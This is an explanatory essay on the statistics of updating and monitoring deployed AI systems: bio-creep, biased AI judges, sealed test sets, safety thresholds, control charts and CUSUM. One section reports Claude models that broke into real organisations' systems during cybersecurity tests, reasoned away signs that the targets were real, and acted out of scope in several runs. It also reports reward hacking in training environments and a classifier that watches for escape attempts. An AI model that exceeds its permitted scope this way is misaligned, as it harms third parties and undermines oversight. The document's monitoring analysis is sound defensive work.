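Many teams release an update unless it scores significantly worse than the current version. Suppose each update lowers the true score by one point, and the team tests the old and new versions on separate sets of 400 items. At the usual 5% significance level, the team will miss the drop about 95% of the time. Ten such updates have a better than even chance of all passing, which would take the true score from 80% to 70%. If the team then compared the tenth update with the original version, it would have about a 90% chance of detecting the decline.

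Statisticians who work on drug trials call this kind of decline bio-creep. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new drug is worse than an existing one by more than an agreed margin. If each new drug only has to come close to the last one approved, a series of approvals can end with a drug much worse than the first.

In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration was considering whether to let manufacturers update medical algorithms under rules agreed in advance. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated several such rules in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They measured sensitivity, the share of people with a condition whom the algorithm correctly identifies as having it, and specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it correctly identifies as not having it. An update had to improve one of these and could worsen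 the other by no more than five percentage points.

In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one of two measures by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which one it lowered. When updates were compared only with the last approved version, about nine were approved, and both measures fell from about 79% to 72%. When updates were compared with every earlier approved version, both measures stayed at about 78%. Noise was not the main cause of the decline in the first case. Each update really was within the allowed margin, so a larger sample would only have made approval more certain.

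Always comparing updates with the original version can fail too. In another simulation, updates first improved and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Both measures ended at about 80% when updates were compared with the last approved version, but at about 75% when they were compared only with the original, which had become too easy to beat. Strict rules also delay good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, the rules that guarded against bio-creep averaged about 75% on each measure over the whole run, while approving everything averaged 79%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) adds that the earlier guarantees hold only if the data do not change over time.

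AI systems that edit themselves often use an even looser rule and keep any change that raises the score. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this rule on small language models whose prompts had little room for improvement. Each run kept 13 to 21 edits based on a 40-item test. On 120 other items, 72–100% of the kept edits showed no gain, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. Hu and Tang looked for a similar decline in one of their settings but found no clear one. Accuracy ended 0.6 points lower, within the range of chance, although the selection score had risen by 12.5 points.

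ZayxShawn's remedy compares the current and new versions on the same items and counts only those on which they differ. A running total starts at 1. Each win for the new version multiplies the total by 1.5, and each loss multiplies it by 0.5. The new version is adopted if the total reaches 20, which eight straight wins from the start would achieve. If the new version is no better than the current one, the total has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often someone checks it.

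This rule accepted almost no useless edits, but it can miss small improvements. When the available gain was about 18 points, it captured 14. Hu and Tang found that a standard significance test on 16 items missed 7 to 12 points of real improvement on the question task. None of the stricter rules they tried beat keeping the version that scored best.

### When an AI judge picks the winner

A larger test set reduces noise but does not correct a grader that makes the same mistake every time. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured how much an AI judge's instruction can affect the results. They audited three commercial AI scribes, which write medical notes from consultations. AI models flagged possible errors in the notes, and judges confirmed or rejected them.

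In one experiment, a model reviewed the same 1,295 possible errors twice, with the same evidence. It confirmed 9.3% when instructed to reject an error if there was any defensible reason to, and 79.0% when instructed to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. Adding a strict judge from another developer, with a third model to break ties, raised the 9.3% by only one percentage point.

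The two results were 70 points apart, and each had a margin of error of about three points either way. Reviewing more notes would narrow the margins but not the gap. Fox and colleagues say neither figure is the true rate, because the rate depends on what counts as an error.

Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) argue in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* that a judge becomes part of the intervention once a team uses its scores to choose a prompt or train a model. They describe a scribe that leaves out a doctor's advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the judge does not check for follow-up advice, the note passes. A team that keeps choosing the prompts with the highest scores may then make such omissions more common, even if it never retrains the model.

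When a judge is biased, more data can make a team more likely to choose the wrong prompt. Suppose prompt A has a true score of 80% and prompt B has a true score of 78%. The judge scores A accurately on average but overlooks some omissions in B's answers and gives B an average of 82%. If the team tests each prompt on a separate set of 400 items, it will choose B about 76% of the time. With 10,000 items each, it will choose B almost every time.

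Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study in which a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points when scored by one judge model, but by only 13.1 when scored by a judge from another model family. The same prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model tested. They acknowledge that the evidence in this field is still early and that several of their claims rest mainly on preprints.

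Recorded outcomes can also be misleading. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) considers a model that wrongly predicts that an intensive-care patient will die. Doctors switch the patient to palliative care, the patient dies, and the record seems to confirm the prediction. If engineers retrain the model on such records, it learns to repeat the mistake while its measured performance looks stable. The paper's simulations mostly used the worst case, in which every such error caused the predicted outcome, so they show how the problem could develop but not how often it does.

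### A sealed test set

A team can remove the winner's curse by retesting the winner on items that weren't used to choose it. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend comparing the winner head to head with the current version on a sealed set of cases not used in development. The team should set the success criteria in advance, and the assessors should not know which system produced each output. Because the team tests only one candidate on the sealed cases, its score there is as likely to be too low as too high.

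This works only while the team doesn't use the results to guide further changes. If it sees a disappointing result, revises the prompt and tests it on the same set again, it is selecting on that set too. Choosing the best of ten equally good versions this way, on 400 items, could overstate the winner's score by up to about 3 points. The team therefore needs fresh items for each new decision, or a rule fixed in advance that limits how much it learns from each test.

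A sealed test is still noisy. Hu and Tang scored the starting and final prompts on 64 unused items, which removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, but the remaining error was still as large as a typical gain. Setting items aside also leaves fewer for choosing among candidates. When Hu and Tang used half of the selection items to choose a winner and the other half to confirm it, the final prompts were 1.6 points worse on average than when they kept the best scorer, though this difference could be due to chance.

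Sealing the test items also doesn't correct a biased judge. If the judge that chose the winner also grades the sealed set, it will miss the same omissions, so someone else has to review at least a sample of the outputs. The test cases must also cover the relevant kinds of failure, which Anthropic's first tests of Claude Code's answer-length limit did not.

Not every change justifies this much effort. Abou Mrad and colleagues would ask for more evidence when a change could harm many people or would be hard to reverse. For a narrow, low-risk change, they would accept a blinded comparison and a monitored rollout. During a serious failure, a team may reasonably release the top-scoring fix immediately. It should then forecast performance from the adjusted score, which was 80.8% in the earlier example, so that it does not mistake an ordinary drop from 84.2% for another fault.

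## When rare incidents drive safety thresholds

Some failures are so harmful that a team can't wait until it has seen enough of them to measure a rate. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in 100,000 answers, the team won't want to wait for ten more cases before acting. Teams guard against such failures with safety thresholds, cut-offs at which a system blocks, escalates or stops, or its operators must act. Teams often have only one or two incidents as evidence for moving a threshold, and their evidence for relaxing it may be that nothing has gone wrong so far.

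### What a threshold trades off

Suppose a chatbot writes 100,000 answers a week, of which 100 are harmful, and a filter blocks any answer whose risk score is above a cut-off. At a loose setting, it blocks 80 of the harmful answers and about 500 (0.5%) of the harmless ones. At a strict setting, it blocks 95 of the harmful answers and about 2,000 (2%) of the harmless ones. The strict setting therefore blocks 1,500 more harmless answers a week to stop 15 more harmful ones, or 100 for each. That trade is worth making to prevent fatal overdoses but not to prevent rude replies.

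The strict setting also raises the reviewers' workload from 19 hours a week to 70, if they spend two minutes on each answer the filter holds back. A team with only 40 hours a week to spare will leave some answers unread, possibly including the worst ones.

Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, analyse a similar problem in services such as hospitals, where an algorithm flags the people who most need help. In their example, 100 people each have a 10% chance of asking for help unprompted and a 60% chance if the service contacts them. If the service has room for 40 people and contacts the 40 with the highest scores, it receives only 30 requests on average. It should contact 60 instead, which by their figures raises the total benefit by about 24%. If it has room for ten and picks at random among those who ask, it should contact 30, because people with less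 need would otherwise take places from people with more, but this raises the benefit by only about 1%.

The loss from a badly chosen threshold can be much larger. In a simulation based on sepsis warnings from eight New York hospitals, Chan and colleagues found that commonly used thresholds lost up to 40% of the best threshold's benefit. The best threshold for a filter similarly depends on how many reviewers the team has. If a team tightens its filter after an incident without adding reviewers, the most serious cases may wait longer.

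### How little a few incidents reveal

Suppose a company has one serious incident in one quarter and four in the next, with the same amount of traffic. If nothing has changed, each of the five incidents was equally likely to fall in either quarter, like the toss of a coin. The chance that four or more of them fell in the second quarter is:

(5 + 1) / 2⁵ = 6 / 32 ≈ 19%

A fourfold rise in incidents is therefore weak evidence that the system has become more dangerous. After a quarter with one incident, the next quarter would need seven to bring this probability below 5%.

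But a test that strict would miss most real deteriorations. It would detect a rise in the average from one incident a quarter to four only about 18% of the time. The counts are still some evidence of a rise, since a split of one and four is 2.6 times as likely after a fourfold rise in the true rate as it is with no change. A team that had put the chance of such a rise at 10% should now put it at about 23%.

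This assumes the incidents are independent. If one determined user caused three of the four, or if press coverage of the first led people to report others, the team can learn even less from the rise.

A record with no incidents can mislead too. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate:

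upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

After 100 cases without an error, the 95% upper bound on the true error rate is about 3%, meaning that any higher rate would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. After 500 clean cases, the bound is about 0.6%. To get it down to 0.1%, a team needs about 3,000 clean cases.

One error should change a team's estimate of the error rate less than people might expect. In 500 cases, it raises the observed rate from zero to 0.2%, but the upper bound on the true rate rises only from 0.6% to about 0.9%. A team that was comfortable after no errors and alarmed after one has probably misjudged at least one of the two results.

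### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months and binds the company, Nolla Health, to a safety protocol. All parties must sign any change to it.

Doctors check the system's work less closely as it gains a record. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out the stages, and ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the patient numbers from the company's announcement:

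1. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently review and approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy.
2. For up to 500 patients, the system prescribes directly, and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week.
3. After that, doctors review a sample of at least 10% of prescriptions each month, along with every reported side effect.

The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To advance, the system needs at least 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. It must also have caught every "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy or severe acne that requires it to block the prescription or hand the case to a person.

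*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports Nolla's claim that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. That is close to the 95% requirement, so luck could decide whether the system passes. The table shows the chance of passing if each case counts once.

| True agreement rate | Chance of passing with 100 cases | Chance of passing with 500 cases |
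|---|---|---|
| 96% | 79% | 89% |
| 92% | 18% | Under 1% |

If judged on 100 cases, a system that meets the standard would fail about one time in five, and one that falls well short would pass almost as often. The Utah Office of AI Policy says a system must show its performance "across hundreds of cases", which would make both errors less common.

Doctors also disagree with one another, so a reviewer's disagreement with the AI doesn't necessarily mean the AI is wrong. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of AI Policy therefore expects companies' public reports to compare the rate at which reviewers disagree with the AI to a measured rate of disagreement between people. Having two doctors independently review each of the first cases could provide that comparison.

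The requirement for no missed hard stops is weaker than it looks because it tests the system only on patients who should have triggered one, and they may be far fewer than the total. If only ten of the first 100 patients should have triggered a hard stop, and the system caught all ten, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is still 26%.

The state can learn even less from the absence of serious adverse events. If such events happened to one patient in 10,000, there would be a 95% chance of seeing none in 500 patients. If they were ten times as common, the chance would still be 61%. Confidence that the pilot is safe has to rest mainly on other grounds, such as the drugs' long record and the ban on oral medicines. That may be enough for acne creams, but the same patient numbers would be poor evidence of safety for a drug with rare, severe side effects.

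Utah has already tightened a similar requirement in an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) records that in April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board signed a letter objecting to the pilot. The Utah Office of AI Policy originally allowed the pilot to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now requires 250 in each group of medicines. If the original 250 had been spread evenly over ten groups, each would have had only 25. With no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would have been 1.2% for the pilot as a whole but 11% for any one group.

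The last stage of the acne pilot has a different weakness, which is that a fault that first appears after the checks have loosened could last longer. Suppose the system writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month and a new fault spoils ten of them. Doctors who review a random 10% have about a 35% chance of seeing none of the ten. In the second stage they would have seen them all.

### Thresholds that only tighten

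Utah starts with strict checks and loosens them as evidence accumulates. If a team instead starts with a loose filter, tightens it after every bad week and never loosens it, chance alone will keep making the filter stricter.

In the weekly audit of 500 conversations, a steady failure rate of 2% produces 17 or more failures in 2.6% of weeks. If the team tightens the filter each time, it will take about 1.4 unneeded steps a year for each metric it watches, with about a 75% chance of at least one in any year. Over five years the team should expect about seven such steps. If each blocks another 0.5% of sound answers, the filter will block about an additional 3.5% of sound answers in response to noise. If five independent metrics all controlled the same filter, the team would reach that total in a year.

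Tightening slows down if it reduces the failures that the audit counts. Suppose the first step lowers the true rate from 2% to 1.8%. A count of 17 or more then occurs in only about 1% of weeks, so the next unneeded step takes about two years on average instead of nine months. Tightening does not slow down if the filter has no effect on those failures, or if the team keeps lowering its limit to match its improved record, so that it always reacts to the worst 2.6% of weeks.

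Loosening the filter after every good week would bring back the over-adjustment of the funnel experiment. To judge whether the filter is too strict, the team also has to check a sample of blocked answers and count how many were sound, because an audit of harmful answers does not measure this.

It is hard to say how often this happens. No AI company seems to have tightened a safeguard after an incident, later relaxed it, and published refusal or false-positive rates for both periods. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether a threshold rose because of real danger or rose by chance and stayed there.

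### When weak evidence is enough

Acting on weak evidence can still be the right decision, because the two possible mistakes rarely cost the same. If p is the probability of a real fault, acting prevents an average loss of p times the loss that the action would avert. That is worth doing when it exceeds the cost of the action, so the rule is:

act if probability of a real fault > cost of an unnecessary action / loss the action would avert

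If an unnecessary pause does one-fiftieth as much harm as the incident it could prevent, a 2% chance of that incident is enough to justify pausing. A team that pauses whenever the probability is exactly 2% will be wrong 49 times out of 50 and still break even, so a long list of false alarms doesn't prove that the team was too cautious.

The rise from one incident to four could easily be chance and is far from statistically significant, but it left the team with a 23% chance that the true rate had quadrupled. At a ratio of 1 to 50, that is more than ten times the probability needed to justify a pause, so dismissing the rise because it might be chance would be a mistake.

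The rule depends on the loss that the action would prevent, which may be much smaller than the total harm. For example, rolling back a release does not fix a fault in a database. The downsides of acting also matter, and they include blocking sound answers, such as advice to a user in a medical emergency. These downsides tend to grow with repetition, since people stop responding to alarms that are usually false. Both the probability and the loss are often guesses. If a team can't say whether the chance of a fault is 0.1% or 5%, a quick check of the logs may be a better first step than acting or waiting, as long as the harm would not happen in the meantime.

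False alarms can make a team too relaxed about a danger that has not gone away. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* illustrates this with a patient who takes an experimental drug against a doctor's advice. The patient is fine after 100 mg, 250 mg and then 500 mg, and each time the doctor warns against taking more. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The earlier warnings were sensible because nobody knew which dose would be dangerous.

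The essay also calculates how much less we should trust a warning when no disaster follows. Suppose one theory gives a 2% chance of disaster on each occasion, another gives no chance at all, and a person initially thinks they are equally likely. After three occasions without a disaster, the probability of the first theory falls only from 50% to 48.5%. Even after 50, it would still be about 27%. Someone who had predicted a 90% chance each time would deserve much less patience, since three occasions without a disaster would reduce that theory's probability from 50% to about 0.1%.

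Not every repeated warning deserves a response. Astral Codex Ten distinguishes dangers that grow over time, like a rising dose, from those that have no reason to grow. An AI system that gets new tools or wider access every few months is more like the first kind, so its safe record under the old conditions is limited evidence about the new ones.

### Incidents that prove something is possible

A single incident can be enough to prove that something can happen, but it is weak evidence of how often it happens. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes such a case. The company tests its Claude models' hacking skills by asking them to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In these tests, it had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration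 at an outside testing company had left a connection open, and the models broke into the real systems of three organisations.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found these three incidents, which involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Failures that rare would hardly show up on a weekly chart. But the tests were supposed to be safe because the models could not reach real systems at all, so one confirmed break-in was enough to refute that assumption, whatever the rate.

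An incident is decisive in this way only if it really happened and contradicts something people were relying on for safety. If a chatbot that normally gives ten bad answers a week gives another one, people learn little because they already knew bad answers were possible. Even a decisive incident doesn't show why it happened or how often to expect it.

Anthropic first described the July incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning the models' tendency to behave as their developers intend. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to poor operational security and two alignment problems. The models had explained away signs that the systems were real, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Fixing only the network connection in July would have addressed only part of the cause.

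The incidents also seemed to show that newer models behaved better. The oldest of the three models carried on after recognising that its target was real, the next recognised this but then reasoned its way out of that conclusion, and the newest stopped. Anthropic warned against relying on this pattern because the three models had faced different situations. Even if all three were equally cautious and only one stopped, there would be a one-in-three chance that it was the newest.

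Estimating the rate is difficult because it depends heavily on the conditions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a similar challenge with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that one of the company's models, Claude Mythos 5, took actions outside the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. That is 21%, with a margin of error from about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. The two sets of tests differed in too many ways for a direct comparison, but an average over many thousands of runs could not have predicted the rate in these 43, because a behaviour that is very rare overall can be common where the circumstances allow it.

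The number of known incidents also depends on how well people search for them. The first review missed some test runs that had internet access, and a fourth incident turned up among them in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

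This is reassuring, but much less so than the 3 / n formula would imply. The formula assumes that the search would catch every incident, and many of the 481 million transcripts came from work where a break-in was never likely. Finding all four known incidents is a useful check on the search, but four is a small number. A search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time.

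### A pause and a permanent change

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23, the day it first saw signs that its models might have reached the internet. It did not identify all three incidents until the next day. Stopping on a suspicion made sense because the company could restart the tests if the suspicion proved wrong, while another break-in might have done irreversible harm.

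A pause is easier to justify than a permanent change because its downsides end when the team lifts it, and the team can use the time to learn more. Suppose a stricter filter blocks answers worth one unit a week and would prevent a loss of 20 units a week if a fault is real. The filter is then worth using when the probability of a fault is above 5%. If the first incident puts the probability at 10%, the team should tighten the filter. If a month of investigation lowers the probability to 3%, the team should go back to the old setting. If it had made the change permanent in the first week, the filter would still be blocking those answers after the evidence stopped supporting it.

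Some lasting changes need little evidence about incident rates because they remove a cause that the team has already found. By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed its cybersecurity evaluations with several new measures. It now requires testers to check that the environment is sealed before each evaluation, and to tell the model not to use the internet rather than say that it has no connection. Anthropic also paused some of its training environments. Most of these were running again after several weeks, but some of the riskiest stayed paused until someone could review them.

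Other lasting changes do involve a threshold. Anthropic built a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person. Its threshold must be strict enough to stop an escape without spoiling legitimate tests. This is the nearest published example of a company tightening its safeguards after an incident and then partly relaxing them, but Anthropic's account does not include the classifier's false-positive rate.

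The same account shows why a low false-positive rate should not be the only goal. In spring 2026, before the incidents came to light, automated monitors flagged training environments in which models could earn rewards by cheating. Human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of these flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic suspects such flaws contributed to the incidents and has since been tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

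If a patient in Utah's acne pilot has a severe adverse event, the Utah Office of AI Policy requires the company to temporarily stop the system from prescribing on its own and return to having doctors review every prescription. One event is weak evidence of a fault. Even if severe reactions happened only once in 10,000 prescriptions, there would be a 63% chance of at least one in the first 10,000. But full review only takes doctors' time and delays acne treatment somewhat, so it is a reasonable precaution while someone finds out what happened. Making it permanent would require evidence that the system causes severe reactions more often than doctors do when they prescribe the same creams, which one case cannot provide.

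## Rules for deciding when to adjust

A team facing a severe incident may have to act before it knows much. In an ordinary bad week it has time to follow a rule, and writing the rule in advance makes the team less likely to be swayed by an alarming latest number. Statisticians have developed several rules for separating a real change from noise. They differ in how quickly they detect a fault and how often they raise a false alarm.

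### A control chart for the weekly audit

A control chart has a centre line at the expected value and a limit on each side, usually three standard deviations away (hence "three-sigma"). When the metric is a failure rate, the limits are:

limits = p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the baseline failure rate and n is the number of conversations audited. With a baseline of 2% and 500 conversations, the standard deviation is 0.63 percentage points and the upper limit is about 3.9%, or 19.4 failures. A count of 20 therefore triggers a review, while a count of 17 does not. The lower limit is about 0.1%, so only a week with no failures falls below it. Chance alone would produce such a week about once in 24,000 weeks, so the team should first suspect a fault in the audit, such as an AI judge that has stopped flagging anything.

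If the true rate stays at 2%, a count of 20 or more occurs in 0.31% of weeks. The average wait for a false alarm is therefore 1 / 0.0031, or about 320 weeks (roughly six years), but there is a 15% chance of one in the first year.

If the true failure rate doubles to 4%, the alarm takes about two weeks on average to go off. A rise to 3% has a 12% chance of setting off the alarm each week, so detection takes about eight weeks on average. About one such rise in eight goes undetected for more than 16 weeks.

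Many charts add a second rule to catch smaller changes. Duclos, Chollet and colleagues (2020) tested one such chart in French hospitals in *Effect of monitoring surgical outcomes using control charts*. It also signals when two of three successive points lie more than two standard deviations from the centre. In the audit, that means two counts of 17 or more within three weeks. With the extra rule, the chart detects a rise to 3% after an average of 5.6 weeks instead of 8.2, but it gives a false alarm about every 244 weeks instead of every 320.

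A signal on the chart is a reason to look for a cause before changing the prompt. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, recommend that a hospital investigate why an algorithm's chart has signalled before deciding whether anything needs correcting.

### Adding up small departures

The basic control chart judges each week by itself, so a run of slightly bad weeks never sets it off. A CUSUM chart can catch it, because it keeps a running total of the excess:

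new total = max(0, old total + this week's failures − K)

signal when the total exceeds H

K, the reference value, should be about halfway between the count the team expects and the count it wants to catch. For counts of 10 and 15 failures, the midpoint is 12.5, which rounds down to 12 for simpler sums. The total rises in weeks with more than 12 failures and falls in weeks with fewer, but it never drops below zero, so a long run of good weeks cannot hide a later fault. H is the decision limit, and raising it reduces false alarms but slows detection. With K at 12 and H at 11, the audit team would wait about 370 weeks on average for a false alarm, slightly longer than with the three-sigma limit.

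In this invented series, the true failure rate rises from 2% to 3% at the start of week 6.

| Week | Failures | Failures − 12 | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 13 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | 11 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | −2 | 0 |
| 6 | 14 | +2 | 2 |
| 7 | 17 | +5 | 7 |
| 8 | 13 | +1 | 8 |
| 9 | 16 | +4 | 12 |

The total passes 11 in week 9, the fourth week of the fault, although no single count has come near 20. If the next four counts were 12, 18, 14 and 20, the three-sigma limit would not signal until week 13. The CUSUM also helps to date the change roughly. Its total was last zero in week 5, so the team can start by checking whatever it released around then.

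On average, the CUSUM catches a rise to 3% in about 4.6 weeks, compared with 8.2 for the three-sigma limit. Both take about two weeks to catch a doubling to 4%. Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, found a similar difference when they monitored the images sent to a medical AI system. Three-sigma limits worked well for spotting individual images of the wrong kind, and CUSUM quickly detected a small but lasting increase in them. In a simulation with 100 chest X-rays a day, their method detected a rise in unsuitable images from 0–1% to 3–5% within two days. A team can run both charts on the same metric, but it will get some false alarms from each.

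### Testing while the data come in

An ordinary significance test assumes that the team looks at the data once. If the team runs a 5% test every week for ten weeks on all the data collected so far, and the system has not changed, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%. That chance grows with further looks. A sequential test accounts for repeated looks.

One version compares two explanations of the data, a failure rate of 2% and a failure rate of 3%:

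evidence ratio = (0.03 / 0.02)^failures × (0.97 / 0.98)^successes

Each failure multiplies the ratio by 1.5, and each success reduces it by about 1%. If the ratio reaches 20, the team concludes that the failure rate has risen. As with the *PACE* rule for accepting prompt edits, the ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 if the rate hasn't changed, however often the team checks. If a new release has raised the rate to 3%, a team that checks weekly will take between three and four weeks on average to detect it.

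The test's result depends heavily on its starting date. If the team starts it in week 6 of the series above, when the fault begins, the ratio is about 84 by week 9. If the team starts it in week 1, the ratio in week 9 is about 1, because the five good weeks count as evidence against a rise. A CUSUM avoids this problem by resetting to zero, but it will raise a false alarm if the team runs it for long enough. The sequential test is therefore better for checking a particular release, and the CUSUM is better for monitoring a system with no end date.

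Some methods combine the two, using a moving limit that keeps the total chance of a false alarm over a fixed period below a chosen level. In their 2022 review, Feng and colleagues simulated one on an imaginary system that forecasts patients' blood pressure. They set the false-alarm rate at 5% for each chart. When they changed the relationship between the inputs and the outcome at the 30th patient, the alarm came at the 35th.

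### What the charts take for granted

All these calculations assume that the team knows the baseline. Ten weeks of audits cover 5,000 conversations, which gives the estimated rate a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. If the estimate is 2% but the true rate is 2.2%, false alarms will come about every 116 weeks instead of every 320. A fault that was already present during those ten weeks is worse, because it will be included in the baseline. The team also needs a new baseline after any deliberate change to the system or the judge.

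The formula for the limits assumes that failures are independent. In the earlier example where 100 users contributed five conversations each, the variance was 1.8 times what it would be with independent failures. The upper limit would then be 22.6 failures, so a count of 20 would be within the normal range. Sampling one conversation per user avoids this source of dependence. Otherwise, the team can estimate the spread from its own weekly counts if the record is long enough and the system was stable over that period.

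The team also has to adjust for any change in the mix of cases. According to *Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine*, a standard CUSUM on surgical deaths can signal because sicker patients have arrived, even though the surgeons are operating as well as before. Hospitals therefore use charts that compare each patient's outcome with that patient's risk before the operation. The simplest kind plots observed minus expected events, and Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, say surgeons can read it without statistical training.

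An AI team can make the same adjustment. Suppose simple questions fail 1% of the time and hard ones 6%. A sample of 400 simple and 100 hard questions should produce 10 failures. If the next sample has 300 simple and 200 hard ones, the expected count is 15, so 15 failures would be ordinary. But the team has to sort the questions by something the AI's answers cannot affect, such as the subject of the first message. If it counts every conversation with a follow-up as hard, a fault that makes users ask again will also raise the expected count, which partly hides the fault.

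Finally, the chart has to plot a metric that the fault would change. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) cites a nine-year study of models that predict acute kidney injury. The models continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, but their risk estimates became less accurate. A control chart of ranking accuracy would not have shown the problem. The review also cites a test in which GPT-4 changed 25.5% of its answers to a radiology exam when researchers repeated the questions several months later, and it treats this as drift. However, some of the answers might have changed even if the researchers had repeated the exam the same afternoon. They would need to measure how many before a chart could show whether the model had changed.

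### When the AI's advice changes the outcome

A harder problem arises when people act on an AI system's predictions. Suppose a system warns that 100 patients' blood pressure is about to fall dangerously low, and without treatment it would be right about 80 of them. Suppose also that treatment prevents half of the episodes that treated patients would otherwise have. If staff treat half of the 100 patients, 60 have an episode. If staff come to trust the system and treat everyone, only 40 do. The share of warnings that seem correct has fallen from 60% to 40%, although the system is just as accurate. Feng and her co-authors wrote in a 2022 review that the more effective the AI is, the faster its performance will appear to degrade. The same thing could happen if a company offers discounts to the customers an AI system expects to leave.

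The cleanest solution is to withhold the predictions from a randomly chosen group of patients and track their outcomes. The review calls this the best approach statistically but says its ethics need examination. Withholding a useful warning may harm a patient, and hospitals usually consider only small departures from normal care in this sort of work.

The system's advice did not alter the outcomes of untreated patients, but its overall accuracy among them can change just because staff have begun to treat more people, since the untreated are mostly patients it considered low-risk. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows that the hospital can instead check whether untreated patients with the same predicted risk have the same rate of bad outcomes as before. This comparison is valid if staff decide whom to treat using only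 information that the hospital records and accounts for. It can also be valid if staff use other information, as long as the resulting bias stays constant over time.

They tried a CUSUM of this kind on a calculator that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The chart signalled during the COVID-19 pandemic when they left the calculator unchanged, but the predictions stayed accurate when they retrained it continually. They also warn that too much trust in a system can delay detection. If staff treat nearly everyone the system flags, few untreated patients remain at high predicted risk, so a fault in those predictions is hard to detect.

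*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares six ways of monitoring a system that predicts which patients will return to hospital. Each pairs one of three standards of performance with one of two sources of data, ordinary records or random assignment to treatment. The strictest standard, that the system is not overconfident for any group of patients, is the most sensitive to change. But an alarm under that standard may concern only a very small group, or may mean that the predictions for that group were never accurate.

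Some of this work is now dated. When the 2022 review appeared, the US Food and Drug Administration required manufacturers to keep approved algorithms unchanged, and most studies of continuous monitoring used simulated data or one private medical dataset. The methods have developed since, but none of the studies described here used a control chart to monitor a deployed language model.

### Finding out whether a change worked

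After an alarm and an adjustment, the chart will probably look better whether or not the adjustment helped. When the two versions can run side by side, giving the change to a random half of users solves this problem, as in the earlier example of the new prompt.

A team can also release a change to everyone except a small comparison group. Suppose 5% of 100,000 weekly conversations stay on the old version. If the team audits 500 of those 5,000 and 500 of the rest, the comparison is as precise as it would be if the traffic were split evenly. Keeping the old version running for several months also reveals a slow decline over many updates, each of which may have looked harmless. The team should not keep the comparison group on a version with a known dangerous fault.

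When several departments or regions need the change, the team can introduce it in stages, in random order. *Early recognition and response to increases in surgical site infections* (Baker, Ilieş and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial that did this in 29 American hospitals. The researchers divided 13 types of operation into six sets and sorted the resulting 105 combinations of hospital and set into 12 groups. Every three months another group began using a new monitoring system, and the groups still waiting served as a comparison. Every group eventually got the new system, which can make such a trial easier to accept.

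When a setting applies to everyone at once, such as a filter cut-off that determines how many answers reach a single review team, the team can randomly assign the next ten weeks to the old or new cut-off and compare the two sets of weeks. Because the team fixes the dates in advance, bad weeks are no more likely to come just before a change than just after it.

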